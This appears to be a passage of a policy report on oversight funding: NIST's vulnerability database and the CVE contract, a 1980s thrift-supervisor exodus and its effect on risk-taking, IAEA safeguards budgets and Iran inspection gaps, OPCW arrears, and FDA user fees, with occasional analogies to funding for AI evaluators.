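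Users also lost a regular second opinion. NIST no longer routinely scores a flaw if the organisation that reported it, which is often the product's maker, has already done so. NIST had warned that companies might score their own flaws too leniently. The Inspector General replied that NIST had offered no evidence of this and that scores depend heavily on who assigns them. In a test, three of the Inspector General's specialists scored 69 flaws, with two rating each flaw. The two ratings matched for only 8 flaws (12%).

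That result could equally support NIST's old practice. If scorers disagree this much, scores are easier to compare when one trained team assigns them all by the same method. The test was also strict, because two ratings matched only if every element was the same. The specialists also lacked the months of training that NIST gives its analysts. Since April, a hospital that sees a score of 7 from one company and 9 from another has had less reason to assume that the flaw scored 9 is worse.

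The Inspector General surveyed people who had signed an April 2024 open letter complaining about the database, and 75% of respondents said they relied on it less than before. They were already unhappy with the database, so the figure probably overstates the loss of trust among users in general. Still, 80% of respondents agreed that it offers data they can't get elsewhere.

NIST could make these changes without asking Congress, because no law names the database or specifies what it must produce. NIST accepted all six of the Inspector General's recommendations, including to develop a strategic plan and set a target date for clearing the backlog.

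### The CVE contract

The CVE list, which supplies most of the database's content, nearly lost its funding a year after the database did. On 15 April 2025, MITRE confirmed that its federal money would run out the next day. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the website would have stayed up, but MITRE would have added no new flaws to the list after 16 April. NIST's analysts would soon have had almost nothing new to work on.

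CISA extended the contract late that night, as Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. The contract was worth $57.8 million, and the extension ran 11 months, to 16 March 2026, according to The Record. CISA later attributed the delay to an internal review of its contracts. If so, slow paperwork brought the CVE list within hours of stopping, even though the contract already included an option to continue.

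Members of the CVE Board, which guides the programme, responded by proposing a private foundation to take it over. They worried about a worldwide resource depending on a single government, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program's 'Quality Era'* (2025). In September 2025 CISA said it was evaluating "potential mechanisms for diversified funding", in a paper quoted by Nextgov/FCW's *CISA weighs 'alternative funding sources' to preserve cyber vulnerability-tracking project* (2025). But CISA also argued against handing the list to a private body, because it said private organisations put shareholders ahead of national security. That is a fair objection to a software company but a weak one to a non-profit such as MITRE, which CISA already relies on.

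The funding now looks more secure, though outsiders can't check the terms. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (CSO Online, 2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract to remove the March 2026 expiry. Unnamed sources told CSO Online that the programme appears to have become a protected line in CISA's budget. The CVE Board heard in January that there would be "no funding cliff in March". But *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*, a French trade report from ChannelNews, says the board has not seen the contract's terms.

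The programme has made much less progress on finding other funders. CISA was still its only federal sponsor in August 2026. Two House Democrats, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would put the programme into law. Tod Beardsley, a CVE Board member who used to work at CISA, explains in a post for runZero (2026) that any money Congress provided could remain available until spent, instead of expiring at the end of the year. The amendment would also let CISA accept voluntary contributions from abroad. Accounts differ on whether the House Rules Committee cleared it for debate, but the House had not voted on it by August. A CISA official welcomed the idea of legal recognition but warned Congress against prescribing how the programme should run.

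The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* goes further and proposes that other governments help pay for a more inclusive successor. So far, Europe has mainly taken on more of the work. Government Executive reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, now oversees some of the European organisations that assign identifiers and wants the same rank in the programme as CISA and MITRE. ENISA also runs a European vulnerability database, but it uses CVE identifiers, so a lapse in the American contract would probably disrupt it too.

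## A US savings-bank regulator that lost most of its supervisors in 1983

A break in oversight can change how the overseen companies behave. Some of the best evidence for this comes from American savings banks in the 1980s. In September 1983, the office that supervised almost 500 of them in five states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas. Most of its supervisors resigned rather than relocate. Over the next two years, the savings banks in those states put more of their money into risky property loans than similar institutions elsewhere did.

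Kandrac and Schlusche measured the difference in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). Both were economists at the Federal Reserve Board, which itself supervises banks. The detailed estimates are in their full draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018), and may differ slightly from the published ones.

### Supervisors and examiners

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks funded and supervised them, under a Federal Home Loan Bank Board in Washington. The thrifts owned the regional banks, so supervisors worked for organisations owned by the firms they oversaw. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), calls the potential for conflicts of interest "quite strong".

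Examiners were a separate group, employed by the Board in Washington. They checked a thrift's books against the rules but could not judge what its loans were worth or ask for corrections. Supervisors visited thrifts, assessed the loans and the managers, and pressed boards of directors to fix the problems they found. Most of those who resigned in 1983 were supervisors. The examiners did not lose staff on that scale, but the move disrupted their work too.

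### From 48 staff to 11

Texas politicians had wanted the office in Dallas since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress had blocked the move. GAO's *Anticipated Benefits of Moving Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, AR* (1981) examined how many employees would move and the effect of losing the others, and recommended that the Board reject the plan. The Board approved it anyway in 1983, and the office moved within months.

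Joseph Settle, the regional bank's president, had warned the Board's chairman that it needed to keep its supervisors, whose skills were "not routinely available in any job market". But the relocation packages were small, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division left, including its chief. That 77% loss was slightly larger than the share of civilian staff the Pentagon's testing office lost in 2025. Only two of the 11 who stayed worked in the field, and they divided the district along the Red River. Each was left with almost 250 thrifts, compared with a normal load of no more than three later in the decade.

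Examinations per thrift fell by 28% in the year after the move, while the national average held steady. Kandrac and Schlusche point out that the true loss was larger, because many of the remaining examinations lasted less than a day instead of several days. The office was slow to replace the examiners it lost. In fiscal 1984 trainees made up 43% of the district's examiners, against 22% nationally, and the office needed an exemption from a government-wide staff reduction to recruit more. Low pay added to the difficulty. The FDIC puts the average salary of a thrift examiner in 1984 at $24,775, compared with $37,900 for an examiner at the Federal Reserve Board, and thrifts regularly hired away the office's experienced examiners.

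The number of examinations did not recover until 1986. At the start of that year the Board borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks. Many of the thrifts they visited had not had a full examination for two or three years. Enforcement actions afterwards were 76% higher than in the previous year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department.

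### Why the move makes a good test

The effect of supervision is usually hard to measure. Supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so a simple comparison could make supervision look like a cause of failure. A recession can also weaken banks and overstretch their supervisors at once. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend note that supervisors have often been scarcest when many banks were in distress.

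The move to Dallas had little to do with the health of the district's thrifts. Its official purpose was easier travel, and the thrifts had no clear preference for or against it. The rules also stayed the same. Kandrac and Schlusche studied only federally chartered thrifts, and the 167 in the district faced the same capital requirements and investment limits as those elsewhere. If their behaviour changed relative to the others, the cause is therefore more likely to be the loss of supervision than a change in regulation.

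The district was not chosen at random, unlike the factories in an experiment in Gujarat, so the result depends on a good comparison group. The main one is all federally chartered thrifts in the other eleven districts. The statistical method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. If, for example, risky loans rose from 10% to 16% of assets in the district and from 7% to 8% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 5 percentage points (6 − 1), and the different starting levels would not matter.

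In simplified form, the equation is:

Rᵢₜ = γ(Dᵢ × Pₜ) + bᵢ + dₜ + controls + eᵢₜ

R is the share of thrift *i*'s assets in risky property investments on date *t*. D equals 1 for thrifts in the district and 0 for others, and P equals 1 from December 1983 on. *b* accounts for lasting differences between thrifts, *d* accounts for anything that affected all thrifts on the same date, and *e* is the unexplained remainder. The controls are local unemployment, income, industry and each thrift's finances before the move. The estimated effect is γ.

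All this assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel if the supervisors had stayed. Nobody can observe that directly, but the groups' risky investments did move in parallel before the office relocated.

### How the thrifts responded

Kandrac and Schlusche counted three kinds of investment as risky: loans on commercial property, loans for buying and developing land, and stakes in subsidiaries that could do business the thrift itself could not, such as building houses. At the end of 1982, these made up 9.8% of assets in the average thrift in the district and 7.3% elsewhere. After the move, the district's share rose by 5.0 percentage points more than the share elsewhere, or by 3.3 points with all the controls. These are averages for the period to June 1985. By the end of 1985, the gap had grown to more than 7 points.

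The district's thrifts also grew 15 to 21% more than the others. Their capital (the cushion that absorbs losses) became less solid because more of it came from accounting items such as goodwill, which a thrift could record as an asset when it took over a business whose debts exceeded the market value of its assets. With all the controls, these items rose by 1.31% of assets relative to other thrifts, while reported capital rose by only 0.31%. Capital excluding these items therefore fell by one percentage point, at a time when the industry average was below 1%. Anyone who relied on the thrifts' headline figures would have thought they were getting safer.

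The extra risk-taking stopped growing when the 250 borrowed staff arrived, which is consistent with thrifts responding to supervision. But oil prices also collapsed in early 1986, so weaker demand for property loans may explain part of the halt.

### Oil, property and deregulation

The region's economy is the most obvious rival explanation. Texas and Louisiana depended heavily on oil, and a property boom followed by a slump could have changed lending there even with a full team of supervisors. Kandrac and Schlusche tested this with narrower comparisons. The results for other oil states come from Kandrac and Schlusche (2019), a set of slides with the same title.

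| Comparison | Effect without controls | Effect with all controls | Approximate 95% range, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| District against all others | 5.0 points | 3.3 points | 1.7 to 4.8 |
| Arkansas against Missouri | 9.1 points | 5.0 points | 0.9 to 9.1 |
| District against five other oil states | 3.0 points | 2.9 points | −0.2 to 6.1 |
| Texas against the rest of the district | 1.1 points | −0.5 points | −3.2 to 2.3 |

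Oil was a small part of the economy in both Arkansas, which lost its supervisors, and neighbouring Missouri, which kept its own. The effect in Arkansas was at least as large as in the whole district, which oil does not easily explain. The comparison with oil states such as Oklahoma and Wyoming gives a similar but less certain estimate. Texas thrifts did not behave differently enough from others in the district to account for the result, and leaving Texas out barely changes it.

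Commercial banks provide another test, because they operated in the same towns and could make the same property loans but had different supervisors. Kandrac and Schlusche matched each thrift with two similar commercial banks and found no statistically significant effect. They describe the estimates, 0.003 to 0.004, as about a thousandth of the effect on thrifts, but they may have confused the units. The margin of error is hundreds of times smaller than for thrifts, in a sample of about the same size, which suggests that the figures are fractions and not percentage points. If so, the estimated effect on commercial banks was 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, about a tenth of the effect on thrifts. That would still support the conclusion, but less strongly.

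Deregulation is a weaker alternative explanation. Laws of 1980 and 1982 let thrifts put up to 40% of their assets into commercial property loans and gave them more freedom to finance construction. The Board also lowered the minimum capital from 5% to 3% of insured deposits. But these changes applied across the country, and the estimates remove anything that affected all thrifts equally. Deregulation could explain the gap only if thrifts in this district had been quicker to use their new freedoms, but the gap opened after the supervisors left. Comparing each thrift in the district with the one elsewhere most similar in age, size, loans and capital gives much the same result. Deregulation probably made the effect larger, since thrifts that could make only home loans would have had fewer ways to take risks.

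Supervision of thrifts elsewhere was also weakened. An FDIC chronology lists cuts to the Board's regulatory and supervisory staff between 1982 and 1985. The study therefore compares thrifts that suffered a severe loss of supervision with thrifts under a weakened system, and the gap might have been wider if that system had been well staffed.

In comments on an earlier draft (2018), Manela, a finance professor at Washington University in St. Louis, called the main finding "quite convincing" but worried about other shocks to such a large region. He suggested two further comparisons. The better one is between thrifts on either side of the district's border. The other, between federal and state-chartered thrifts in the same area, would not have worked well because most state-chartered thrifts had the same supervisors and lost them too. The ranges in the table are probably too narrow, because only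 one district lost its supervisors and the ranges allow for shared conditions within a county but not across the whole region.

### Failures and their cost

The evidence on failures is less solid. Kandrac and Schlusche used thrifts outside the district to estimate how much each kind of risk raised the odds of failure, then applied those estimates to the extra risk inside the district. They concluded that the odds of failure were 30% higher there, which they translate into about 24 additional failures and a $5.4 billion cost to the government's insurance fund.

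They call this calculation naive, and it may well be too high. Multiplying the average effects in their tables gives an increase in the odds closer to 15%, so they may have used the larger effects from late 1985. In their version, the chance of failure rises by 5 percentage points, which would mean eight or nine extra failures among 167 thrifts. The figure of 24 therefore seems to include state-chartered thrifts, which the main estimates leave out.

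Even a small fraction of $5.4 billion would be far more than the supervisors cost. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, a high figure for the time, the 37 people who left would have cost $3.7 million a year. The $5.4 billion is still a small part of the national crisis, which Federal Reserve History's *Savings and Loan Crisis* estimates cost taxpayers up to $124 billion.

Thrifts that failed in the district were also unusually expensive to close. They cost the insurance fund an average of 81% of their assets, weighted by size, compared with 36% in the next most expensive district. With controls, the cost was about 30 percentage points higher than in other districts. Buyers took on a smaller share of the failed thrifts' assets, which left more bad loans with the government. The failed thrifts were also more likely to have been short of capital a year before they closed, a sign that they had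 stayed open too long.

These cost figures compare districts only after the move, because there were too few failures before 1983 to measure a change (Kandrac and Schlusche 2017, an earlier version of the paper). This makes the property slump harder to rule out as an explanation for the costs than for the lending. Commercial banks that failed in the district were not especially costly, which counts against a purely regional explanation, but they may have had less money in property.

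### From a relocation to a budget cut

The Dallas office had permission to hire and a large city to recruit from, but it still took more than two years to return to normal. AI evaluators that lose specialists to better-paid jobs at developers could expect a similar delay after their funding returned. They would also find it harder to borrow replacements. Dallas had eleven sister offices doing the same work under the same rules, and ten of them sent people. The eleventh, San Francisco, sent no one because California's thrifts were also in trouble, so borrowing staff would have been little help in a nationwide shortage.

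A budget cut could do less damage than the relocation or more. It could do less because managers who have to cut posts can at least try to keep their best people and cover the riskiest firms, whereas in Little Rock the staff decided for themselves who would leave. It could do more because a cut also takes away the money for replacements, and companies may read it as a sign that the government wants lighter oversight, which they had less reason to infer from the relocation. The near-total loss of a field team is also weak evidence about a 10% cut, which might have a tenth of the effect or almost none.

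Thrifts in 1983 were also unusual companies. According to the FDIC, 515 of 3,146 were insolvent at the end of that year, not counting goodwill and similar items. The owners of a nearly bankrupt thrift had little to lose by gambling, and insured savers had little reason to withdraw their money. Manela asked whether the supervisors had mainly been restraining the managers of such thrifts. Kandrac and Schlusche found no clear difference between thrifts with more and less capital, but their estimate is too imprecise to settle the question.

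Evidence from healthier times supports the same conclusion. Manela describes a study he co-wrote in which banks whose supervisor had closed its local office paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) found that unexpectedly lenient supervision is associated with more risk-taking later, although a lenient supervisor, unlike an absent one, can still notice a disaster.

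It is less certain that AI developers would react as the thrifts did. A supervisor could demand changes from a thrift's board, so the thrift gained freedom when examiners stopped visiting. Most AI evaluators can only report what they find, so a developer would gain less from their absence unless it expected their reports to affect its sales, its reputation or the law.

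## How nuclear inspections are funded and kept rigorous

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation with 180 member states, sets limits in advance on how long a problem at a nuclear site may go unnoticed. For example, if 8 kg of separated plutonium disappears, the agency aims to find out within a month. Governments pay for this work, including those whose sites the agency inspects, but the two largest contributors have been paying late. In June 2026 the agency had only enough cash to operate until mid-August.

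### How much material, and how soon

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's checks on those declarations are called safeguards. Inspectors check whether declared material has gone missing, whether anyone is misusing a declared plant, and whether the country has undeclared material or plants.

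Planning starts from the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a country might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency then sets a time within which it should detect the loss of that amount. IAEA (2022), the official glossary of safeguards terms, covers both measures. The main values are:

| Material | Significant quantity | Standard detection time |
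|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors mostly run on uranium that contains 3 to 5% uranium-235. A country would have to enrich that fuel much further to make a bomb, which is why the agency allows a year.

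The times roughly match how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the estimates assume that the country already has every plant it needs for the conversion, has tested the processes and has built the rest of the bomb. These assumptions are cautious, but the goals are less so for material already in metal form. The agency estimates that a country could convert plutonium metal in 7 to 10 days, well inside the one-month limit. The 8 kg figure is also open to dispute, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

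### Checking a power reactor

A used fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods) from a large power reactor contains roughly 4 or 5 kg of plutonium, so two assemblies hold about one significant quantity. Under the traditional approach, inspectors verify all the fuel once a year and return every three months to check the used fuel. Between visits, cameras watch the storage pond, and seals show whether anyone has opened the reactor. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and while it lasts, inspectors don't have to measure everything again.

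If there is a gap in the record, inspectors have to recheck the fuel. Suppose a pond holds 500 assemblies and the country has replaced two with dummies. If inspectors test *n* assemblies at random, with an instrument that always detects a dummy, the chance of missing both is about (1 − *n*/500)². Testing 342 assemblies reduces that chance to 10%. If the inspectors have time to test only half as many, it rises to 43%.

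The pond example is invented, but it shows the advantage of fixing the quantity and the time first. The agency can then work out how many checks it needs and tell its members how a smaller budget would affect the odds of detection. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent of the 8 kg threshold, so they have a harder time showing that a budget cut has made their work inadequate.

### Who pays

Members' assessed contributions fund the IAEA's regular budget. The draft resolution *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets each country's share for 2026. The formula starts from the United Nations scale, which reflects national income, and reduces what poorer countries pay towards safeguards. Like an industry levy, it divides the cost among members without letting them choose their own shares.

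The shares are very unequal. The United States and China together account for 45% of the budget, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a September 2026 Korea Times column by John Carlson and John Tilemann, who was chief of staff to two of the agency's heads. Their combined share of the €442.1 million regular budget is about €199 million.

IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) divides the operating part of the 2026 budget as follows:

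| Programme | 2026 budget | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear verification | €171.4m | 39% |
| Policy, management and administration | €94.6m | 22% |
| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | €48.5m | 11% |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | €47.7m | 11% |
| Nuclear safety and security | €42.8m | 10% |
| Managing technical cooperation | €31.1m | 7% |
| Total | €436.1m | 100% |

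Members disagree about these priorities. In July, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained that safeguards take most of the regular budget and leave help for developing countries dependent on donations. The share is actually 39%, or just over half if administration is excluded. Iran is under investigation, but many members joined the agency partly for help with medicine, farming or energy, and they have little reason to support more money for inspections alone.

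### Budgets that stand still

Carlson and Tilemann trace the agency's tight budgets to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of large Western contributors. In the 1980s the group began to press UN bodies for "zero real growth", meaning budgets that rise only in line with prices. This demand later became "zero nominal growth", which keeps budgets fixed, so inflation reduces what they can buy.

The agency proposed zero real growth for 2026 and 2027, but members agreed only to zero nominal growth. This cut the proposed budget by 3.8% a year, or €51.0 million over the two years. Most of the loss comes in the second year, because the missing increases add up:

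- 2026: €442.1m × 0.038 ≈ €16.8m
- 2027: €442.1m × (1.038² − 1) ≈ €34.2m

In May 2026 the G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, pointed out that the updated 2027 budget kept the freeze, which meant another 3.8% reduction in real terms. If verification costs rise at the same rate, the €171.4 million for 2027 will buy what about €159 million bought in 2025.

The IAEA has found €4.4 million in savings over the two years, less than a tenth of the €51.0 million. According to the agency's figures, its 2025 budget had already relied on earlier savings, including 27.9 full-time posts. The amount of material under safeguards is at a record level. The EU told the agency's budget committee that repeated freezes are real cuts and are not sustainable.

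### When members pay late

Managers can plan around a frozen budget, but late payment is harder to manage because it leaves the agency without the cash to carry out a programme its members approved.

At the end of 2025, members owed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) €124.2 million in regular contributions, an unprecedented sum, according to the EU (2026) statement on that year's accounts. That amount would fund almost three and a half months of operations. The external auditor, India's Comptroller and Auditor General, gave the accounts a clean opinion, and in early May 2026 the EU still described the agency's overall financial health as stable. Five weeks later, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the board that the money would last only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not paid for 2026, including some of the largest contributors, according to the EU's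 *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

In November 2025 the EU (2025) warned of a "serious liquidity situation" at the IAEA and stressed the importance of the Working Capital Fund, the agency's reserve for cash shortfalls. The agency had also run short in 2023, when Nuclear Engineering International estimated that almost half of the required money had not arrived. Members' payments improved in 2024, but only temporarily.

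The formula sets how much each member owes but does little to make members pay on time. The only penalty is the loss of voting rights, which applies to members more than two years in arrears. A large contributor can therefore pay many months late every year and keep its vote. Carlson and Tilemann call the delays "bullying behaviour" and warn that late payers could gain undue influence over the agency's priorities, though they don't cite a finding that changed as a result. Even when a member pays late for other reasons, the agency has to postpone or cancel work while it waits for the money.

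The agency's inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr power plant in mid-September, so it was still operating after August. That doesn't show that inspections elsewhere went ahead as planned.

### What voluntary money pays for

The agency also depends on voluntary contributions. Its regular budget does not cover €159.4 million of the operating activities planned for 2026, more than a quarter of the total, and the agency can carry these out only if it finds donors. The figure covers all its programmes, so it does not show how much of the inspection work is unfunded.

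Some governments hold down the regular budget and pay separately for programmes they consider vital. This gets urgent work done, but Carlson and Tilemann warn that it can give donors disproportionate influence and make the agency's work look less neutral. A country that doubts a finding about its nuclear programme can point out that its rivals paid for the investigation.

### The 2015 Iran deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the agency had to verify limits on enrichment and stocks that went well beyond ordinary safeguards. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, said the work would need an extra $10.6 million a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. The money would pay for new inspectors, monitoring equipment and its upkeep.

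That was about €9.2 million at the time, or roughly 5% of the verification budget for 2026. The agency could not add it to a budget that members had already agreed, so it relied on donations at first. In August 2015 Amano warned that donations for monitoring an earlier interim deal would run out at the end of September. That monitoring cost about €800,000 a month. Some members of the US Congress also wanted to block American money for the new work.

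Donations let the agency start the inspections quickly, and enough governments contributed to keep them going. From 2017 the regular budget covered a little over half of the annual cost, mainly for inspectors and the wider access that Iran had accepted. This gave the core of the work a steadier source of funding, but members had to fit the cost within a tight budget limit. Donors still had to provide the rest, about €4 million a year, through yearly appeals.

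Funding the additional monitoring did not guarantee that it would continue. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran stopped allowing the monitoring in February 2021.

### Doing more with fewer visits

The IAEA acknowledges in a brochure that funding for safeguards has not kept pace with demand, and describes new technology as a way to work more efficiently "without compromising performance". Some cameras and electronic seals now send data to the agency, so inspectors don't always have to travel to collect it. The agency has also modernised its laboratories and computer systems.

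The agency has made a larger change in how it decides where to send inspectors. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) describe a move from the pre-1991 system to "integrated safeguards" and then to the "state-level concept". In the pre-1991 system, inspectors mostly applied the same schedule to similar plants in every country. Under the state-level concept, planners work out how a particular country could obtain material for a bomb and which steps would take longest, then concentrate on those steps.

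A country with power reactors but no known plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel could make a bomb from that fuel only if it had a hidden extraction plant. If the agency has looked for one and concluded that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it can allow more time for detecting any diversion of the used fuel, and so replace most of the quarterly visits with an annual check and occasional inspections at short notice. By the end of 2021, 69 countries without nuclear weapons were under integrated safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

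Critics worry that fewer visits weaken detection, and simple arithmetic partly supports them. If a country removes fuel just after the annual check, quarterly inspections would detect it within three months. A single extra visit on a random day of the year has only a 25% chance of falling within those three months. Remote cameras could make detection much more likely, but only while the country leaves them in place, and Iran removed 27 cameras in June 2022.

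The saving also depends on the agency correctly concluding that there is no hidden plant, which is harder to establish than the number of fuel assemblies in a pond. Separately, Russia and some other members objected between 2012 and 2014 that the state-level concept gave the agency's staff too much discretion over which countries to inspect more closely.

The agency replied that it uses technical criteria, still verifies declared material in every country and stays within its legal agreements. It also says the new methods have made safeguards more effective as well as cheaper. The best evidence for this is Iraq, which pursued a secret weapons programme before 1991 while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. More visits to those sites would probably not have found the programme, but analysing satellite images and visiting other places might have.

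There are therefore good reasons to change methods even without a shortage of money. But a tight budget gives managers a reason to accept a longer detection time when the evidence about a country is weak. If they did, the agency would meet its goals only because it had relaxed them, much as NIST shortened its official queue by reclassifying old flaws.

### Iran after June 2025

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety, according to its November 2026 report, as published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November.

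Inspectors returned to many of Iran's undamaged sites in autumn 2025, as Grossi told the board in an IAEA (2025) statement. They stopped all field work again in February 2026 because of a new war and resumed with a routine inspection at Bushehr around the start of June. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) states that staff had visited Iran only once since the 2025 strikes, but Grossi's statements contradict this.

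By June 2026 the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at the bombed sites, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to an IAEA (2026) statement. If all of that uranium is enriched to 60%, the maximum JNS reports, it contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities. The standard detection time for such material is one month, but by mid-November 2026 inspectors had not seen it for about 17 months.

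More money would not have closed this gap, because the agency can inspect only the sites it can reach, just as AI evaluators can't test unreleased models that developers withhold. Iran says inspectors can't return to the damaged sites until the war has ended permanently and the United States has met its demands, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied that blaming his country for the disruption confuses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster Press TV. The attacks did cause the first interruption, but Iran's conditions have since prolonged it.

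In January 2026 the agency told Iran that without information and access it could not conclude that the material remained in peaceful use. Its November report made the same point without claiming that Iran had diverted anything. Setting the inspection rules in advance helps, because anyone can compare a gap of 17 months with the required one month. Nobody can claim to have verified uranium that inspectors haven't seen, whereas a weapons tester with too little time can still call a test adequate.

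### Access without money

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the ban on chemical weapons, had the opposite problem in Syria, with access but too little money. After the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, its inspectors worked with the new authorities and found large quantities of undeclared weapons. But by November 2026, the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026).

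The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) cites weapons expert Greg Koblentz as saying that the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution to the watchdog by October. The unpaid €13.6 million would cover about two thirds of the watchdog's shortfall. The watchdog had already spent an €8 million reserve, and its head told staff that it would pause operational activities in December and reconsider its plans for 2027, including deployments to Syria.

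Paying the arrears would solve most of the OPCW's immediate problem if its staff stay and Syria remains willing to cooperate. In Iran, inspectors would first need permission to enter the sites. They would then have to find the uranium, measure it and account for the months when nobody was watching. A cash shortage at the IAEA could eventually cause similar gaps in monitoring elsewhere if it kept the agency from maintaining cameras or replacing seals, and later payments could not recreate the missing records.

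## How company fees fund US drug review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has less trouble collecting fees from drug companies than the international inspectors of nuclear and chemical weapons have getting governments to pay on time. As Tabarrok explains in *An FDA Report Card*, the FDA must approve a new drug as safe and effective before anyone can sell it in the United States. If a drug would bring in $500 million a year, each month of delay in approval costs its maker about $42 million in sales, nine times the fee for a full application.

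Until 1992, taxpayers alone paid for drug reviews. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of that year let the FDA charge companies and hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA promised faster decisions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) compares an average review time of more than 29 months in 1992 with a median today of 12 months for standard applications and 8 for urgent ones. The Chamber represents businesses and wants the fees renewed, and comparing an average with a median exaggerates the improvement if a few very slow reviews raised the 1992 average. But other accounts also show a large fall in review times.

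### How the FDA sets and divides the total

The fee programme runs in five-year cycles. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the drug industry over how much money the agency needs and how quickly it will review drugs. It sets out the resulting goals in a "commitment letter", takes public comments and sends the package to Congress, which passes a law to put it into effect. Congress has renewed the programme six times, most recently in 2022.

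Each year within a cycle, the FDA calculates a new fee total by adjusting a base amount for inflation, expected workload, hiring costs and the size of its reserve. The base for fiscal 2027 is $1.515 billion, almost 6% more than the year before, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, by the regulatory professionals' society RAPS.

By law, about 20% of fee revenue comes from application fees and 80% from yearly charges on prescription drugs already on the market. The FDA sets the application fee by dividing the 20% share by the number of paying applications it expects. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) describes that number as a ten-year average. A full application with clinical data costs $4,600,753 in fiscal 2027. The yearly charge was just over $400,000 in fiscal 2025, and a company may owe it separately for different strengths of the same drug.

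The application fee fell by 1.7% in 2027 even though the base rose. Lachman Consultants suggest that staff cuts or a recovery in the number of applications could explain this. A recovery in applications fits the figures better. If the adjustments were similar in both years, the FDA must have divided the total among 7 or 8% more applications.

Setting the total first also removes one obvious conflict of interest, because the FDA has little to gain financially from approving a drug. A company pays the application fee whether the FDA approves its drug or refuses it. An approval adds a product that owes the yearly charge, but the FDA then divides roughly the same total among more products.

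### The public-funding floor and the reserve

Congress worried from the start that fees would replace public money. The law therefore lets the FDA collect and use the fees only if public funding stays above a floor, based on 1997 levels and adjusted for inflation. The FDA must also spend a minimum amount of public money on drug review, with a small margin for error. If Congress cut the FDA's public budget to just below the floor, it would put about $1.5 billion in company fees at risk, so drug companies have a strong reason to oppose such a cut.

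Even with the floor, fees can pay for a growing share of the work. In 2008 they covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If a programme half funded by fees doubled in real terms while public money only kept up with inflation, fees would cover 75% of it and Congress would still have met its obligation. The actual share has risen to roughly two thirds or more in recent years. Fees supply about half of the FDA's total budget, which also covers work such as food safety, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, argues that the fees give Congress less reason to fund the agency. The floor limits that effect but can't reverse it.

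The FDA can carry unspent fees over to later years. Under the current agreement, it aims to hold at least 10 weeks of operating costs in reserve and must lower its fees if the reserve exceeds 14 weeks. Few of the AI evaluators described earlier have a published rule like this.

### Budget cuts, shutdowns and layoffs

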